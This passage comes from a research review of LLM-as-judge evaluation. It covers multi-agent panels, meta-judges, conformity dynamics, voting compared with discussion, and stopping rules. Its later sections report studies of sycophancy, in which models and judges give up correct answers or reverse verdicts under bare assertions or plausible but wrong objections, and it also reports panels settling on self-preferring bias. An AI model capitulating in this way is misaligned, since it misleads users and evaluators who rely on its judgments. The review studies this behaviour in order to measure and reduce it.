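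A further experiment suggests that the critic's own sensitivity to order is part of the problem. Ma and colleagues used a critic based on PINE, a method that alters a model's internals so that the order of the answers cannot affect its output. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, consistency on MT-Bench when the answers were swapped was 0.793 before discussion. It fell to 0.648 after three rounds with another copy of GPT-4o mini as the critic, but rose to 0.831 with the PINE critic. Criticism therefore does not always make a judge less consistent. However, PINE only addresses position bias, and the PINE critic ran on an older model, which may also have made it less persuasive.

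### Judges that read independent verdicts

A meta-judge is a model that reads verdicts from several judges and produces the final one. The judges don't see one another's work, so no judge can abandon a correct verdict because of another's argument. Unlike majority voting, this method takes the judges' reasons into account.

Ma and colleagues tried two versions, one in which the meta-judge selected the best verdict from the pool and one in which it read them all and wrote a new one. Average consistency was 1.4 percentage points lower than for a single judge, compared with 8 points lower for the panels. Most of the 1.4-point drop came from pools of two verdicts. With three or four, consistency did not differ significantly from that of a single judge. When GPT-4o mini wrote its own verdict from a pool of four, consistency under swapped order on the user-feedback pairs rose from 0.793 to 0.854.

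The meta-judge's advantage could come from the independence of the verdicts or from the absence of a critic instructed to object. A fairer comparison would include a panel whose members were free to agree.

Meta-judges were also poor at recognising an impartial verdict. When the PINE model was added to the pool, they picked its verdict less often than they would have by choosing at random. Ma and colleagues suggest that a meta-judge may favour the verdict with the most compelling explanation. If so, it has the same weakness as a judge that prefers the long answer about the shop.

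### A strict judge and a lenient judge

Ma and colleagues measured consistency but not accuracy. Song, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, compared panels' scores directly with human scores. People had scored 600 Korean essays for content, organisation and expression, and 700 summaries of news articles for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. All scores ran from 1 to 5. Six models acted as judges, including GPT-4o mini and several small and medium-sized models from the Gemma and Qwen families.

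The main panel had a strict judge and a lenient judge, both played by the same model. Each scored the text alone, then read the other's scores and reasons and revised its own over four rounds. The final score was the average of the two judges' scores.

Three of the other conditions show which part of this design changed the results. A strict judge working alone shows the effect of the role without discussion. A panel of two neutral judges keeps the discussion but removes the contrast between roles. A strict–lenient panel whose members see each other's reasons but not each other's scores tests for anchoring, the tendency of a judgment to drift towards a number the judge has just seen.

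| Procedure | Essays: RMSE | Essays: Spearman | Essays: mean score | Summaries: RMSE | Summaries: Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 0.644 | 0.504 | 3.345 | 0.682 | 0.458 |
| Strict judge alone | 0.973 | 0.499 | 2.733 | 0.884 | 0.447 |
| Neutral panel | 0.733 | 0.451 | 3.249 | 0.687 | 0.447 |
| Strict–lenient panel | 0.935 | 0.424 | 2.900 | 0.813 | 0.409 |
| Strict–lenient panel, numbers hidden | 1.040 | 0.399 | 2.767 | 0.994 | 0.368 |

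The single judge came closest to the human scores on every measure of agreement. The strict–lenient panel marked the essays more than half a point below the human average of 3.486. Song and colleagues report that the panel's scores also fell well below the midpoint between the scores of a strict judge and a lenient judge working separately. In discussion, the strict judge lowered the lenient judge's scores by more than it raised its own.

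The prompts may explain part of this. In the English translation of the essay revision prompt, the lenient judge must lower any score it gave without evidence, while the strict judge may, but need not, raise a score that was too harsh. The instructions for summaries were more even-handed, and the panel's average score for summaries was still lower than the single judge's, but only by about 0.1 points.

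When the two judges could not see each other's scores, the panel's errors relative to the human scores grew and the judges disagreed more. Anchoring on shared scores therefore does not explain the poor results.

Song and colleagues conclude that most of the added error came from the clash of roles and little from the discussion itself. This seems right for absolute scores. On the essays, RMSE rose by 0.089 with a neutral panel and by another 0.202 with strict and lenient roles. On the summaries, the neutral panel did almost as well as the single judge.

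The essay rankings show the opposite, with discussion doing more harm than strictness. A single strict judge ranked the essays about as well as a single ordinary judge (0.499 compared with 0.504), while two neutral judges who discussed their scores ranked them less well (0.451).

A rough calculation shows why the two measures diverge. RMSE squared equals the average error squared plus the variance of the errors. Without its average error of −0.75 points, the strict judge's RMSE would be about 0.62, much like the single judge's 0.63, but the neutral panel's would still be 0.69 and the strict–lenient panel's 0.73. These figures are approximate because the published ones are averages over six models. An evaluator with some human-scored essays could largely correct a strict judge by adding a constant to its scores. The panels' remaining errors varied from essay to essay, so no constant would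 remove them.

The neutral panel and the single judge also had differently worded prompts, so comparing their scores does not fully isolate the effect of using a panel. The single judge for the summaries had instructions to be "strict and consistent", which probably lowered its scores a little.

Panels that gave the strict and lenient roles to different models were still less accurate than Gemma 3 27B alone, which had an RMSE of 0.528 on the essays. Pairing it with Gemma 3 12B gave 0.690 when the larger model was strict and 0.639 when it was lenient. With Qwen3.5 9B as the strict judge and Gemma 3 27B as the lenient one, RMSE reached 1.143, so a poorly chosen second model can make the scores much less accurate than a good judge's alone.

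### Roles that divide the work

ChatEval seemed to need judges with different roles, but in Song and colleagues' tests different roles made the scores worse. Both findings can hold because "role" covers very different instructions. Telling one judge to be strict and another to be lenient changes the standard each applies but gives neither anything new to look for. A role can instead direct a judge to a part of the work that others may neglect.

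This approach suits machine translation because a translation can be fluent but wrong. In *M-MAD* (2025), Feng, Su and colleagues have models discuss separate dimensions of translation quality. A judge that checks only accuracy should penalize a mistranslated drug dose even if the sentence reads well.

*Multi-Agent-as-Judge* (2025), by Chen, Lu and colleagues, presents MAJ-Eval, which bases its judges' roles on people with a stake in the text, such as a teacher, a parent and a child for a reading exercise. Such roles are most useful when people judge the text by several standards. An evaluator can also test the roles by comparing each simulated stakeholder with real ones.

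Both designs avoid pitting strict standards against lenient ones, and Song and colleagues' results are not evidence against them. But Song and colleagues also observe that earlier studies of multi-agent judging did not systematically test whether it brings scores on individual criteria closer to human scores. Such a test would need to compare the panel with a single judge using the same list of criteria, because the list may help more than the discussion.

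### How a slight preference becomes a consensus

Judges that share a slight bias may end up with a strong one after discussion. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, explains this with a model that physicists first used for magnets. Each judge tends to adopt the choices it has just read, much as each atom in a magnet tends to line up with its neighbours.

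Let each judge's choice between two answers count as +1 or −1, and let m be the average. If m is 0, the panel is evenly split, and if it is 1, everyone has picked the same answer. With small random fluctuations left out, the average in the next round is

m_next = tanh[(λzm + h) / T].

Here λ is conformity, or how strongly other judges' choices influence a judge, z is the number of other judges it can see, and h is the judges' own preference, whether justified or biased. The temperature, T, is a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, and barely changes numbers near zero.

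For a panel with no preference of its own (h = 0), a small lean therefore grows by a factor of about λz/T in each round. The conformity threshold is the point where this factor equals 1. Below it, the lean dies out, and above it, the lean grows until almost everyone agrees. For example, suppose 55% of the judges prefer one answer, which gives a starting average of 0.1. With a factor of 2, the average rises to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85 and 0.94 over five rounds, by which time 97% prefer that answer. With a factor of 0.5, the average shrinks to 0.05 and then 0.025. The change at the threshold is sharp only in very large groups, and is gradual in a panel of three to ten judges.

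Okawa tested the idea on judging, using 148 pairs of MT-Bench answers, each with one answer from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5. Six copies of GPT-3.5 discussed each pair for seven rounds. At low temperatures, the panel settled within one or two rounds on a strong preference for GPT-3.5's own answers, and it agreed less with human labels. Both problems were smaller at higher temperatures. A panel of GPT-4 judges showed the same pattern of self-preference, but that result is harder to interpret because GPT-4's answers were probably often better.

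Low temperature can also produce agreement without conformity, which makes the effect of conformity difficult to isolate. If identical judges share a slight preference and little randomness enters their choices, nearly all of them will give the same verdict even if they never talk. In the formula, setting λ to 0 and making T very small also pushes m towards 1 or −1. In the judging experiment, the bias did grow over the early rounds, so discussion evidently contributed to it.

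Conformity also varies between models. Okawa estimated λ from a task with no correct answer, in which models assigned jobs to a man or a woman. λ was highest for DeepSeek V3 and also positive for the Llama models. It was negative for the GPT models, so discussion alone is unlikely to turn a slight lean among GPT models into a consensus.

The theory predicts that mixing models weakens a biased consensus, because judges with different preferences and degrees of conformity do not all shift together. Okawa compared groups of three identical models with groups that combined GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek, again on a task with no correct answer. The final average ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 in the uniform groups and from −0.5 to 0.2 in the mixed ones.

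In the judging task, however, Okawa varied the temperature of a single model instead of mixing models. Ten copies with temperatures from 1.3 to 1.7 showed less self-preference and agreed better with people than copies that shared one temperature. The experiments therefore support mixing models to weaken shared bias, but they did not test whether a mixed panel gives more accurate verdicts. Song and colleagues' results with pairs of Gemma and Qwen models are a reason for caution.

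### When agreement is evidence of correctness

People often trust a verdict more if several judges agree on it. This makes sense if the judges reached it separately and don't tend to make the same mistakes. If three judges are each right 70% of the time when choosing between two answers, and their errors are independent, they will all agree in 37% of cases and be right in 93% of those. In the other 63% of cases, they will split two to one, and the majority will be right only 70% of the time.

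If the judges then discuss their scores and the odd one out always gives in, the panel is unanimous every time but right in only 78% of cases, the same as a majority vote before the discussion. The discussion hasn't improved accuracy, and the evaluator can no longer use split votes to tell which verdicts are doubtful.

The inference is even weaker if the judges share a bias, as six copies of GPT-3.5 do when they compare GPT-3.5's answers with another model's. They may all agree before the discussion starts and be wrong for the same reason.

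Agreement among judges is useful to the extent that they agree more often when they are right than when they are wrong. Good arguments can widen that difference if they change the minds of mistaken judges but not of correct ones, while social pressure narrows it. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, tested such pressure by telling models how to regard one another. Groups of three models answered difficult multiple-choice questions, saw each other's answers, and revised their own twice. Only the description of the models' relationships changed between conditions.

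When every model's description included an instruction to regard the others favourably, trust their statements or be open to their influence, the groups usually answered fewer questions correctly than groups with no such description. In some conditions, the groups with these instructions reached consensus more often, but that consensus was less often right. The instruction to be open to influence produced the least accurate consensus of the three. These models were answering questions, not grading answers, but a panel's instructions can create the same pressure, for example by telling judges to improve their scores in light of their colleagues' opinions, which implies that those opinions are worth following.

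Even describing the models as neutral towards one another gave different results from saying nothing about their relationship. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend leaving such descriptions out by default when accuracy is the goal, and reporting both how often the group reaches a consensus and how often that consensus is correct. For a panel of judges, this means recording each judge's verdict before it reads the others'.

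## Discussion compared with independent votes

Unlike a single judge, a panel of three produces three verdicts, and its members talk to one another. Judges that vote without seeing one another's work also produce several verdicts but have no discussion, so they are the natural comparison for a panel. If their vote is just as accurate, the extra verdicts explain the panel's success, and the discussion added expense without improving accuracy.

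### The jury calculation

Two judges' errors are independent if learning that one judge is wrong about an item doesn't change the probability that the other is wrong about it. If three such judges choose between two answers and each is right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. With seven judges, it would be right 87.4% of the time. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority is less accurate than a single judge, and with three judges it is right 35.2% of the time.

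Now suppose that on half the items the three judges are always right together or wrong together. On those items the majority is no more accurate than one judge, so overall accuracy is 0.5 × 78.4% + 0.5 × 70% = 74.2%. This is half the gain over a single judge that independent votes would give. Adding more judges would still help, but accuracy would approach only 85%, compared with 100% if the judges were fully independent.

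Judges who read one another's verdicts can end up making the same mistakes. If the second and third judges see the first one's verdict and adopt it on the same random half of the items, the panel scores 74.2%. Each judge is still right 70% of the time, so checking them one by one would not reveal the problem.

Judges also make errors on the same items without communicating, because some items are hard for all of them. Suppose each judge is right 90% of the time on two thirds of the items and 30% of the time on the rest, which still averages 70%. A majority vote of three judges raises accuracy to 97.2% on the easier items but lowers it to 21.6% on the harder ones, so overall accuracy is only 72%.

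Copies of one model often make the same mistakes, so adding more of them improves a majority vote less than adding independent judges would. Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, found that Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the better answer in 63.7% of the pairs in JudgeBench. A majority vote of seven independent judges with that accuracy would be correct on 77.8% of pairs, but seven copies of Gemini reached 66.1%. For this reason, Qu, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *BetaConform*, replace the binomial distribution, which assumes independent judges with the same accuracy on every item. They estimate a group's accuracy with a mixture of two or more Beta-Binomial distributions, which let accuracy vary between items.

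### Why a round of discussion may change nothing on average

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) analyses what happens when models answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. Its mathematical model represents each participant's belief as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The participant's chance of giving an answer is the share of balls in that answer's colour. After each round, the participant adds one ball of the matching colour for every answer it has read, including its own.

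Let S be the number of balls in the urn, p the share that stand for the right answer, and n the number of answers the participant reads. If those answers are right with an average probability of p, about np of them will be right, and the expected share after the round is

E[p_new] = (pS + np) / (S + n) = p.

For example, a participant with seven balls for the right answer and three for a wrong one expects 2.1 of the three answers it reads to be right. Its expected share of balls for the right answer is then 9.1 / 13, still 70%. Some discussions raise the share and others lower it, but the average stays the same. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

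The result needs the answers that participant i reads to be, on average, as likely to be right as its own:

(1/n) Σ pⱼ = pᵢ.

This holds when identical models all read one another's answers. It can fail when each model reads only its neighbours' answers in a line or a ring, because their beliefs diverge. When the models differ but all read one another's answers, the group's combined belief is still a martingale if every urn starts with the same number of balls.

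The theorem covers each participant's accuracy, but under the same assumptions the majority vote can become less accurate. If three participants each start with seven balls for the right answer and three for the wrong one, one round of discussion lowers the vote's accuracy from 78.4% to 78.0%. If their starting beliefs are weaker, at 0.7 and 0.3 of a ball, the vote's accuracy after the round is 74.5%. All three add the same balls during the round, so their next errors coincide more often.

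The theorem's most important assumption is that participants count answers and ignore the reasons for them, so a flawless proof and a lucky guess each add one ball. The theorem therefore shows that discussion has no average effect if good reasons persuade no better than bad ones, but whether good reasons persuade better is the point in dispute.

### What the experiments in "Debate or Vote" found

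Choi and colleagues ran five copies of a model on seven sets of questions, six of them on problem-solving. Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 72.1% alone, 76.9% when the five copies voted, and 73.8% with the best of nine forms of discussion. The corresponding figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%. More rounds of discussion usually lowered the average.

Qwen's gap comes from one set of 100 arithmetic questions, on which the vote scored 99% and the discussion 76%. On the other six sets, the two methods are nearly equal, at 73.2% and 73.4%. For Llama, the vote still leads by 2.3 points when the arithmetic set is excluded. With three copies of GPT-4 on four sets, the two methods differed by about a point or less in most cases.

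The paper also tracks the models' average accuracy from round 1 to round 5 and calls it essentially flat, as the theorem predicts. That description is generous for Qwen's accuracy in formal logic, which fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. The round 1 averages also seem to have been measured after the first exchange. Qwen scored 81.4% on arithmetic when it worked alone but averaged 54.0% at round 1, so the first exchange probably lowered its accuracy substantially, and a martingale doesn't predict that drop either.

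The way a program extracts the final answer from a model's text can change whether discussion or voting scores higher. On grade-school maths problems, discussion scored 75.3% and voting 67.0% with an older extraction method. When Choi and colleagues told the models to write their answers in a fixed format, discussion scored 88.7% and voting 94.0%. Some of the gains that earlier papers credited to discussion may have come from misread answers.

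They also tried to steer the discussion towards correct answers. Letting a model keep its answer whenever it matched the majority raised Qwen's average to about 76%, still no better than the plain vote. Using the answer key to stop models from abandoning right answers raised it to as much as 83.6%. The models often produced the right answer but had no reliable way of recognising it during the discussion.

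### The case for discussion among judges

Hu and colleagues studied judging directly and reached a more favourable conclusion. In their procedure, seven copies of a model give separate verdicts, then read the earlier responses and give new ones. They stop when all seven agree or after ten rounds, and the majority decides. Hu and colleagues call this a debate, though it is a panel in the sense used here.

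Their theorem states that the final verdict is more likely to be right than a vote on the first verdicts:

P(majority of final verdicts is right) > P(majority of first verdicts is right).

The argument starts from "concepts", meaning possible interpretations of a task. A judge that reads the responses z₁ to zₙ about a task x updates its belief in a concept θ by Bayes' rule:

P(θ | x, z₁ … zₙ) ∝ P(θ) × P(x | θ) × P(z₁ | θ) × … × P(zₙ | θ).

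Hu and colleagues make five assumptions. The first three are that the right concept is the most likely to produce a right verdict, that the task fits that concept better than any other, and that no judge rules out any concept at the start. The fourth is that the judges' responses are independent once the concept is fixed, and the fifth is that at least one of the first responses fits the right concept better than any wrong one.

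In Choi and colleagues' theory, a model counts each response it reads as one vote for that response's answer, while in Hu and colleagues' theory it treats the response as evidence. A response based on the right concept therefore pushes its readers towards the truth in the second theory. In the repair and damage formula, gains and losses cancel on average under the first theory, while the second assumes that gains exceed losses.

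The proof has two gaps. The first is the claim that one good response is enough to raise everyone's accuracy, when the other responses also count. If one response favours the truth by two to one and two others favour the same error by two to one, the reader's odds of believing the truth are halved. The second is the claim that the first vote is about as accurate as the average judge, with a small error that vanishes in large groups. With independent judges, the gap between the vote's accuracy and the average judge's is 8.4 percentage points for three judges and 17.4 for seven, and it grows with the size of the group. At best, the proof shows that discussion improves each judge, which is not enough to show that it beats a vote.

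The experiments moderately support discussion. Hu and colleagues tested up to four models on each of six datasets. The panel beat the vote in 15 of 22 comparisons, lost six and tied one. The average gain was 0.3 points. Only five differences were larger than the published margins of error, and three of those were losses.

The panel did better on the tasks closest to grading. It won ten of 14 comparisons and gained 1.2 points on average on the four datasets where the task is to choose between two responses. It lost 1.2 points on average on the other two, where the task is to judge whether a statement about sport is plausible or which of three answers is true. The largest gain was on LLMBar, which tests whether a judge can tell which response follows an instruction. Gemini's accuracy there rose from 77.8% to 81.8%.

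Gemini, the strongest model tested, gained from discussion on all six datasets, while Qwen did worse with it on four. This fits the idea that discussion helps only when judges can recognise a good argument, although four models are too few to establish it.

### When to stop a discussion

Most of the movement in these panels happened early. On JudgeBench, by the second round, usually either all seven judges were right or none were. Hu and colleagues therefore stop the discussion when the results settle. After each round, they count how many of the seven judges are right on each item and fit a mixture of two Beta-Binomial distributions to the counts. They then compare the fitted curve with that of the previous round:

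D = the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions.

The discussion stops once D has stayed below 0.05 for two rounds in a row. This happened after two to eight rounds, and accuracy was at most about one point lower than after ten rounds. In a separate test with Gemini, however, discussions under this rule lasted four to eight rounds and scored only 0.1 to 0.6 points higher than those with a fixed limit of three.

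Applying the rule also requires knowing which judges are right, so it can't be used on items without an answer key. An evaluator could choose the number of rounds using labelled items, then use that number for all other items.

*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) proposes a rule for deciding when to stop discussing each item. After each round, an LLM judge rates the consensus from 0 to 1. A program adds up the evidence that the discussion has usefully converged, and ends the discussion when the total crosses an upper or lower limit or the rounds run out. The method comes from the statistician Abraham Wald. Its error guarantees assume that successive ratings are independent, which they are not in a discussion, because each round responds to the last. Both rules detect that opinions have settled, but a panel can settle on the wrong verdict.

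### Comparing methods at equal cost

The number of calls understates how much computation a discussion uses, because models must read messages as well as write them. Suppose five models each write a 300-token answer, then a 300-token reply in each of two discussion rounds. They write 4,500 tokens in total, but if each model reads all five previous messages before each discussion round, they also read 15,000. A vote among five models needs only the 1,500 tokens of initial answers, plus the question. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning*, measure a discussion by the total length of its messages, which would miss the 15,000 tokens read. Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026), in *iMAD*, count both the tokens read and the tokens written.

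| Experiment | Task | Vote | Discussion | Cost of vote | Cost of discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, Qwen, average of seven sets | Mostly solving | 76.9% | 73.8% | 5 calls | 15 calls |
| Fan and colleagues, medical exam questions | Solving | 77.3% | 81.9% | 3,482 tokens | 4,034 tokens |
| Fan and colleagues, grade-school maths | Solving | 74.5% | 76.4% | 3,622 tokens | 3,446 tokens |
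| Ji and colleagues, harder medical questions | Solving | 41.1% | 42.2% | 5.0 times a single answer | 10.7 times a single answer |
| Hu and colleagues, Gemini on JudgeBench | Judging | 66.1% | 68.1% | 7 calls | Up to 77 calls |

Only the two comparisons by Fan and colleagues come close to using equal compute, and discussion did better in both. The likely reason is temperature. Choi and colleagues set it to 1, so their five answers varied. Fan and colleagues set it to 0 by default, which makes repeated answers nearly identical, so a vote among them improves little on a single answer. If their vote used the default, it was a weak baseline. The experiment by Ji and colleagues has the same problem, and its vote of five scored only 1.2 points higher than a single answer.

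No experiment in the table gives the vote both as many tokens as a long discussion and enough randomness for the extra verdicts to differ. Hu and colleagues would need to compare their panel with a vote over dozens of separate verdicts from the same model. The extra verdicts might add little, since those from seven copies of Gemini already overlapped so much. A vote among different judges would be a stronger baseline.

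### Discussing only the doubtful items

An evaluator can save money by discussing only the items where the first answer is probably wrong. According to the repair and damage formula, discussing an item raises expected accuracy only if the chance that its first answer is right is below r / (r + d), where r is the repair rate and d is the damage rate.

In Fan and colleagues' test on grade-school maths, discussion among three models corrected 67% of the wrong answers and made 20% of the right ones wrong. At those rates, discussion improves accuracy only when the first answer is less than about 77% likely to be right, assuming the rates are the same for easy and hard questions.

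The iMAD system chooses which questions to discuss. A single model writes an answer, argues for an alternative and states its confidence in each. A program then extracts 41 features of the question and response, such as hedging words and sentence structure, and a small classifier uses them to decide whether to start a discussion. The researchers trained the classifier on two datasets that they did not use in the tests.

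On the maths problems, iMAD started a discussion for 22% of the questions. It kept most of the corrections and avoided most of the errors that discussion introduced, so accuracy rose to 84.8% and average token use fell to 1,025. On the medical exam, it matched full discussion (82.0% compared with 81.9%) with about a third of the tokens. A simpler rule, which started a discussion whenever the model's stated confidence was low, reached only 72.6% on the maths problems, because models often stated high confidence in wrong answers.

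The maths result may overstate the benefit of discussion. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 71.3% on the benchmark on its own, while the much smaller Qwen model scored 87.1% on a sample of it in Choi and colleagues' tests. Some of the corrected answers may originally have been cut short or badly formatted, in which case a second attempt would have fixed them without discussion.

All of this concerns solving problems. A simple version for judging would collect three separate verdicts and have the judges discuss only the items where they differ. If the judges are independent and each is right 70% of the time, they would still need to discuss 63% of the items. At 90% accuracy, they would need to discuss only 27%. Good judges would therefore skip the most discussion, but they also have the most correct verdicts that discussion could overturn.

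### Choosing an answer without discussion

In about 13 to 14% of the medical questions Ji and colleagues tested, at least one model had the right answer at the start, but the system reported a wrong one after discussion. When the most common first answer was wrong and a less common one was right, a committee whose members read one another's answers still reported that wrong answer 73% of the time. Pooling the evidence without showing who had given which answer reduced this to 60%. Making groups of five complete six full rounds raised the cost to between 33 and 49 times that of a single answer, with no consistent gain.

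The researchers then tried an approach that takes less compute, in which the models never talk to each other. A judge reads the reasoning behind eight separate attempts, without seeing how many reached each answer, and ranks them. Across 81,390 groups of eight attempts, a majority vote picked the right answer 63.8% of the time, and the judge's first choice was right 69.0% of the time. A vote that gave more weight to higher-ranked attempts did best, at just under 71%.

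Whether the judge helped depended on how often the model got the question right. On questions where fewer than one in eight attempts were right, the judge's first choice beat the vote by 6.0 points. Judges rank answers poorly on the hardest questions, but the vote nearly always fails on them, so a judge can beat it by succeeding occasionally. On questions where more than five in eight attempts were right, the judge's first choice did 3.2 points worse than the vote.

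The judge's lead over the vote also shrank with more attempts, from 13.5 points with two attempts until it disappeared by 16. The judge's cost per 1,000 extra correct answers rose from $0.10 with two attempts to $6.28 with 14. These figures come from one main model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and results can be very different with other models. With 16 attempts from Mimo v2.5 with its reasoning turned off, the vote scored 20.3% and the judge 57.7%.

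### From solving problems to judging answers

Voting probably helps less in judging than in problem solving. When a question has many possible answers, the wrong votes can be split among them. If 40% of attempts are right and the rest are spread evenly over six wrong answers, a large vote will almost always pick the right answer. When a judge compares two answers, all its wrong votes go to the same one, so if it is right 40% of the time on an item, a large vote will almost always be wrong.

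The martingale argument applies more easily to judging, because it treats a verdict like any other answer. But the one judging task in Choi and colleagues' experiments, choosing the more helpful or less harmful of two texts, provides little evidence about discussion. Voting scored 48.7% with Qwen, about the same as guessing, and 56.1% with GPT-4. The labels record human preferences, and if a group of models can't predict them, voting and discussion can do little to help.

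Ji and colleagues' selection experiment is a test of judging, but it relies on having several attempts at a question with a definite answer. Essays offer no matching answers to count. An evaluator who wants a score for one essay would normally average the judges' scores instead. If each score has a random error with variance σ², and any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average of n scores is

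σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n.

Averaging the scores of three judges removes two thirds of the error variance if their errors are independent. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging removes only one third, and it cannot remove more than half however many judges there are. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the judges share, such as marking every long essay down by a point.

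## Changing a verdict under challenge

Voting and averaging leave each judge's verdict unchanged, but questioning and discussion can improve a verdict only by changing it. A judge may change its verdict for a good reason, such as a fact or argument it had missed, or it may capitulate, which means giving way to pressure that has no bearing on the question. An examinee may change its answer for either reason too.

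A change can be unjustified even if the new verdict is right, because a judge that gives way to every objection will correct some of its mistakes by accident. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) treats Bayes' rule as the standard for a justified change. As with contradictions in cross-examination, a challenge is evidence against a verdict only if it is more likely when the verdict is wrong than when it is right.

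A judge has no reason to change its verdict if the challenger is a program that sends the same objection after every verdict, but the same words are real evidence if they come from a careful reader who objects only after finding a fault. The judge usually can't tell which kind of challenger it has, so it has to rely on the content of the challenge.

### Three kinds of challenge

Suppose a judge has preferred the long answer about the shop, and a challenger points out that the cut applies to the raised price and so takes off 24, not 20. The argument is correct and new to the judge, so the judge should change its verdict.

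Suppose the judge has preferred "4% lower" and the challenger asks only "Are you sure?" The judge can redo the sum, but it should reach the same verdict.

The challenger might instead use algebra to argue that if the price is p, the rise adds 0.2p and the cut removes 0.2p, which leaves p. This looks careful, but the cut is 20% of 1.2p, or 0.24p. The judge should find the error and keep its verdict.

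An examinee should respond in the same way. If it abandons a right answer, the examiner may take the change as a sign that the answer was wrong. If a judge abandons a right answer, the error enters the results directly.

Models change their answers less often when they are simply questioned than when they are given a rival answer. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), "Are you sure?" led models to change 4 to 11% of their answers, while explicit false claims changed 15 to 34%. *Not One Belief* (2026) separated the statement "you are wrong" from the alternative answer that usually comes with it, and found that for short factual questions the alternative accounted for almost all of the effect.

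### The same argument as a reply or side by side

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested whether models respond differently to an argument when it is presented as an objection. Eight models answered 300 multiple-choice questions from each of five datasets, covering everyday knowledge, logic, medicine and academic subjects, and wrote out their reasoning. For each model, the researchers then selected questions on which another model had given a different answer. They chose these so that the first model was right about half the time, and the other model was right whenever the first was wrong.

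In one condition, the model received the opposing answer and its reasoning as a user's reply in the conversation. In the other, it saw the question, its original answer and the opposing answer in a single prompt, and picked the answer it judged more accurate. The table shows how often each model adopted the opposing answer.

| Model | All questions: reply | All questions: side by side | First answer right: reply | First answer right: side by side |
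|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 36.5% | 31.7% | 27.5% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.2% | 26.5% | 23.5% | 13.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 34.4% | 28.0% | 20.8% | 16.3% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 74.6% | 66.1% | 66.5% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.6% | 46.1% | 26.8% | 35.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.0% | 56.5% | 80.3% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65.1% | 40.6% | 49.6% | 25.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 77.9% | 53.4% | 66.7% | 35.5% |

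Seven of the eight models conceded more often to a reply, the Llama models by a wide margin, while GPT-4o mini did the opposite. Because a reply comes from a user, arrives last and asks the model to reverse itself, the experiment can't show which of these differences matters. It does suggest a simple precaution for panels, which is to put two conflicting verdicts and their reasons into a fresh prompt instead of sending one judge's objections to the other.

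### Detailed reasoning and bare assertion

Kim and Khashabi also varied how much reasoning the reply contained and how the user phrased it. The next table gives averages over the eight models. Its last column is the rate of accepting right challenges divided by the rate of accepting wrong ones, so a model that accepted both equally often would score 1.

| Form of challenge | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Ratio |
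|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, full reasoning | 55.7% | 31.1% | 1.8 |
| Formal reply, full reasoning | 66.4% | 45.2% | 1.5 |
| Formal reply, half the reasoning | 51.9% | 34.3% | 1.5 |
| Formal reply, answer only | 31.7% | 16.4% | 1.9 |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 64.5% | 42.5% | 1.5 |
| "The answer should be C." | 92.9% | 75.7% | 1.2 |

Detailed but wrong reasoning nearly tripled the rate at which models gave up right answers, from 16.4% to 45.2%. Correct reasoning also helped them give up wrong answers, so the content of the argument had some effect. In a sample of 319 replies, another model rated the reasoning behind successful challenges slightly above the original reasoning, and the reasoning behind unsuccessful ones below it. But the ratio of helpful to harmful changes was no better with full reasoning than with half of it, and was lower than with none.

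The most effective challenge gave no reason. When told "The answer should be C", the models switched to C 84.5% of the time, whether or not C was right. The formal reply that gave only an answer contained the same information and succeeded 24.1% of the time, but it included a request to weigh that answer against the model's earlier analysis. Some models may have treated the blunt version as an instruction or as a correction from someone who had the answer key.

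These challenges raised accuracy overall because half of the first answers were wrong. The repair and damage formula gives a gain of about 11 percentage points for full reasoning in a reply and about 12 for the side-by-side prompt. If 80% of the first answers had been right and the repair and damage rates had stayed the same, accuracy would have fallen by about 23 points with the reply and 14 points with the side-by-side prompt.

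### Verdicts that withstand repetition but not objections

The models in that experiment reconsidered their own answers. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, challenged judges that had compared other models' answers. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini judged 100 pairs of answers from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, a similar set of open-ended requests. Repeating the original prompt changed 2 of 200 verdicts, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none.

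The researchers then sent challenges that each named one answer as better. Some only expressed doubt about the verdict, some said outside experts disagreed with it, and some gave reasons. When the challenge always favoured the answer the judge had rejected, the judge reversed 49% of its verdicts. Among reversals on the 86 pairs with available human preferences, 64% were harmful, meaning they moved away from the human choice.

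That 64% mostly reflects how often the first verdicts matched the human choice, rather than the effect of the challenges. They matched 68% of the time, so reversing verdicts at random would have been harmful in 68% of cases. The judges did barely better, reversing 45% of the verdicts that matched the human choice and 54% of those that did not.

In a further test, the researchers chose which answer the challenge would favour without regard to the first verdict. Judges reversed only 19.4% of their verdicts and showed no net shift towards the favoured answer. They chose it 49.4% of the time after the challenge and 51.3% of the time after a neutral request.

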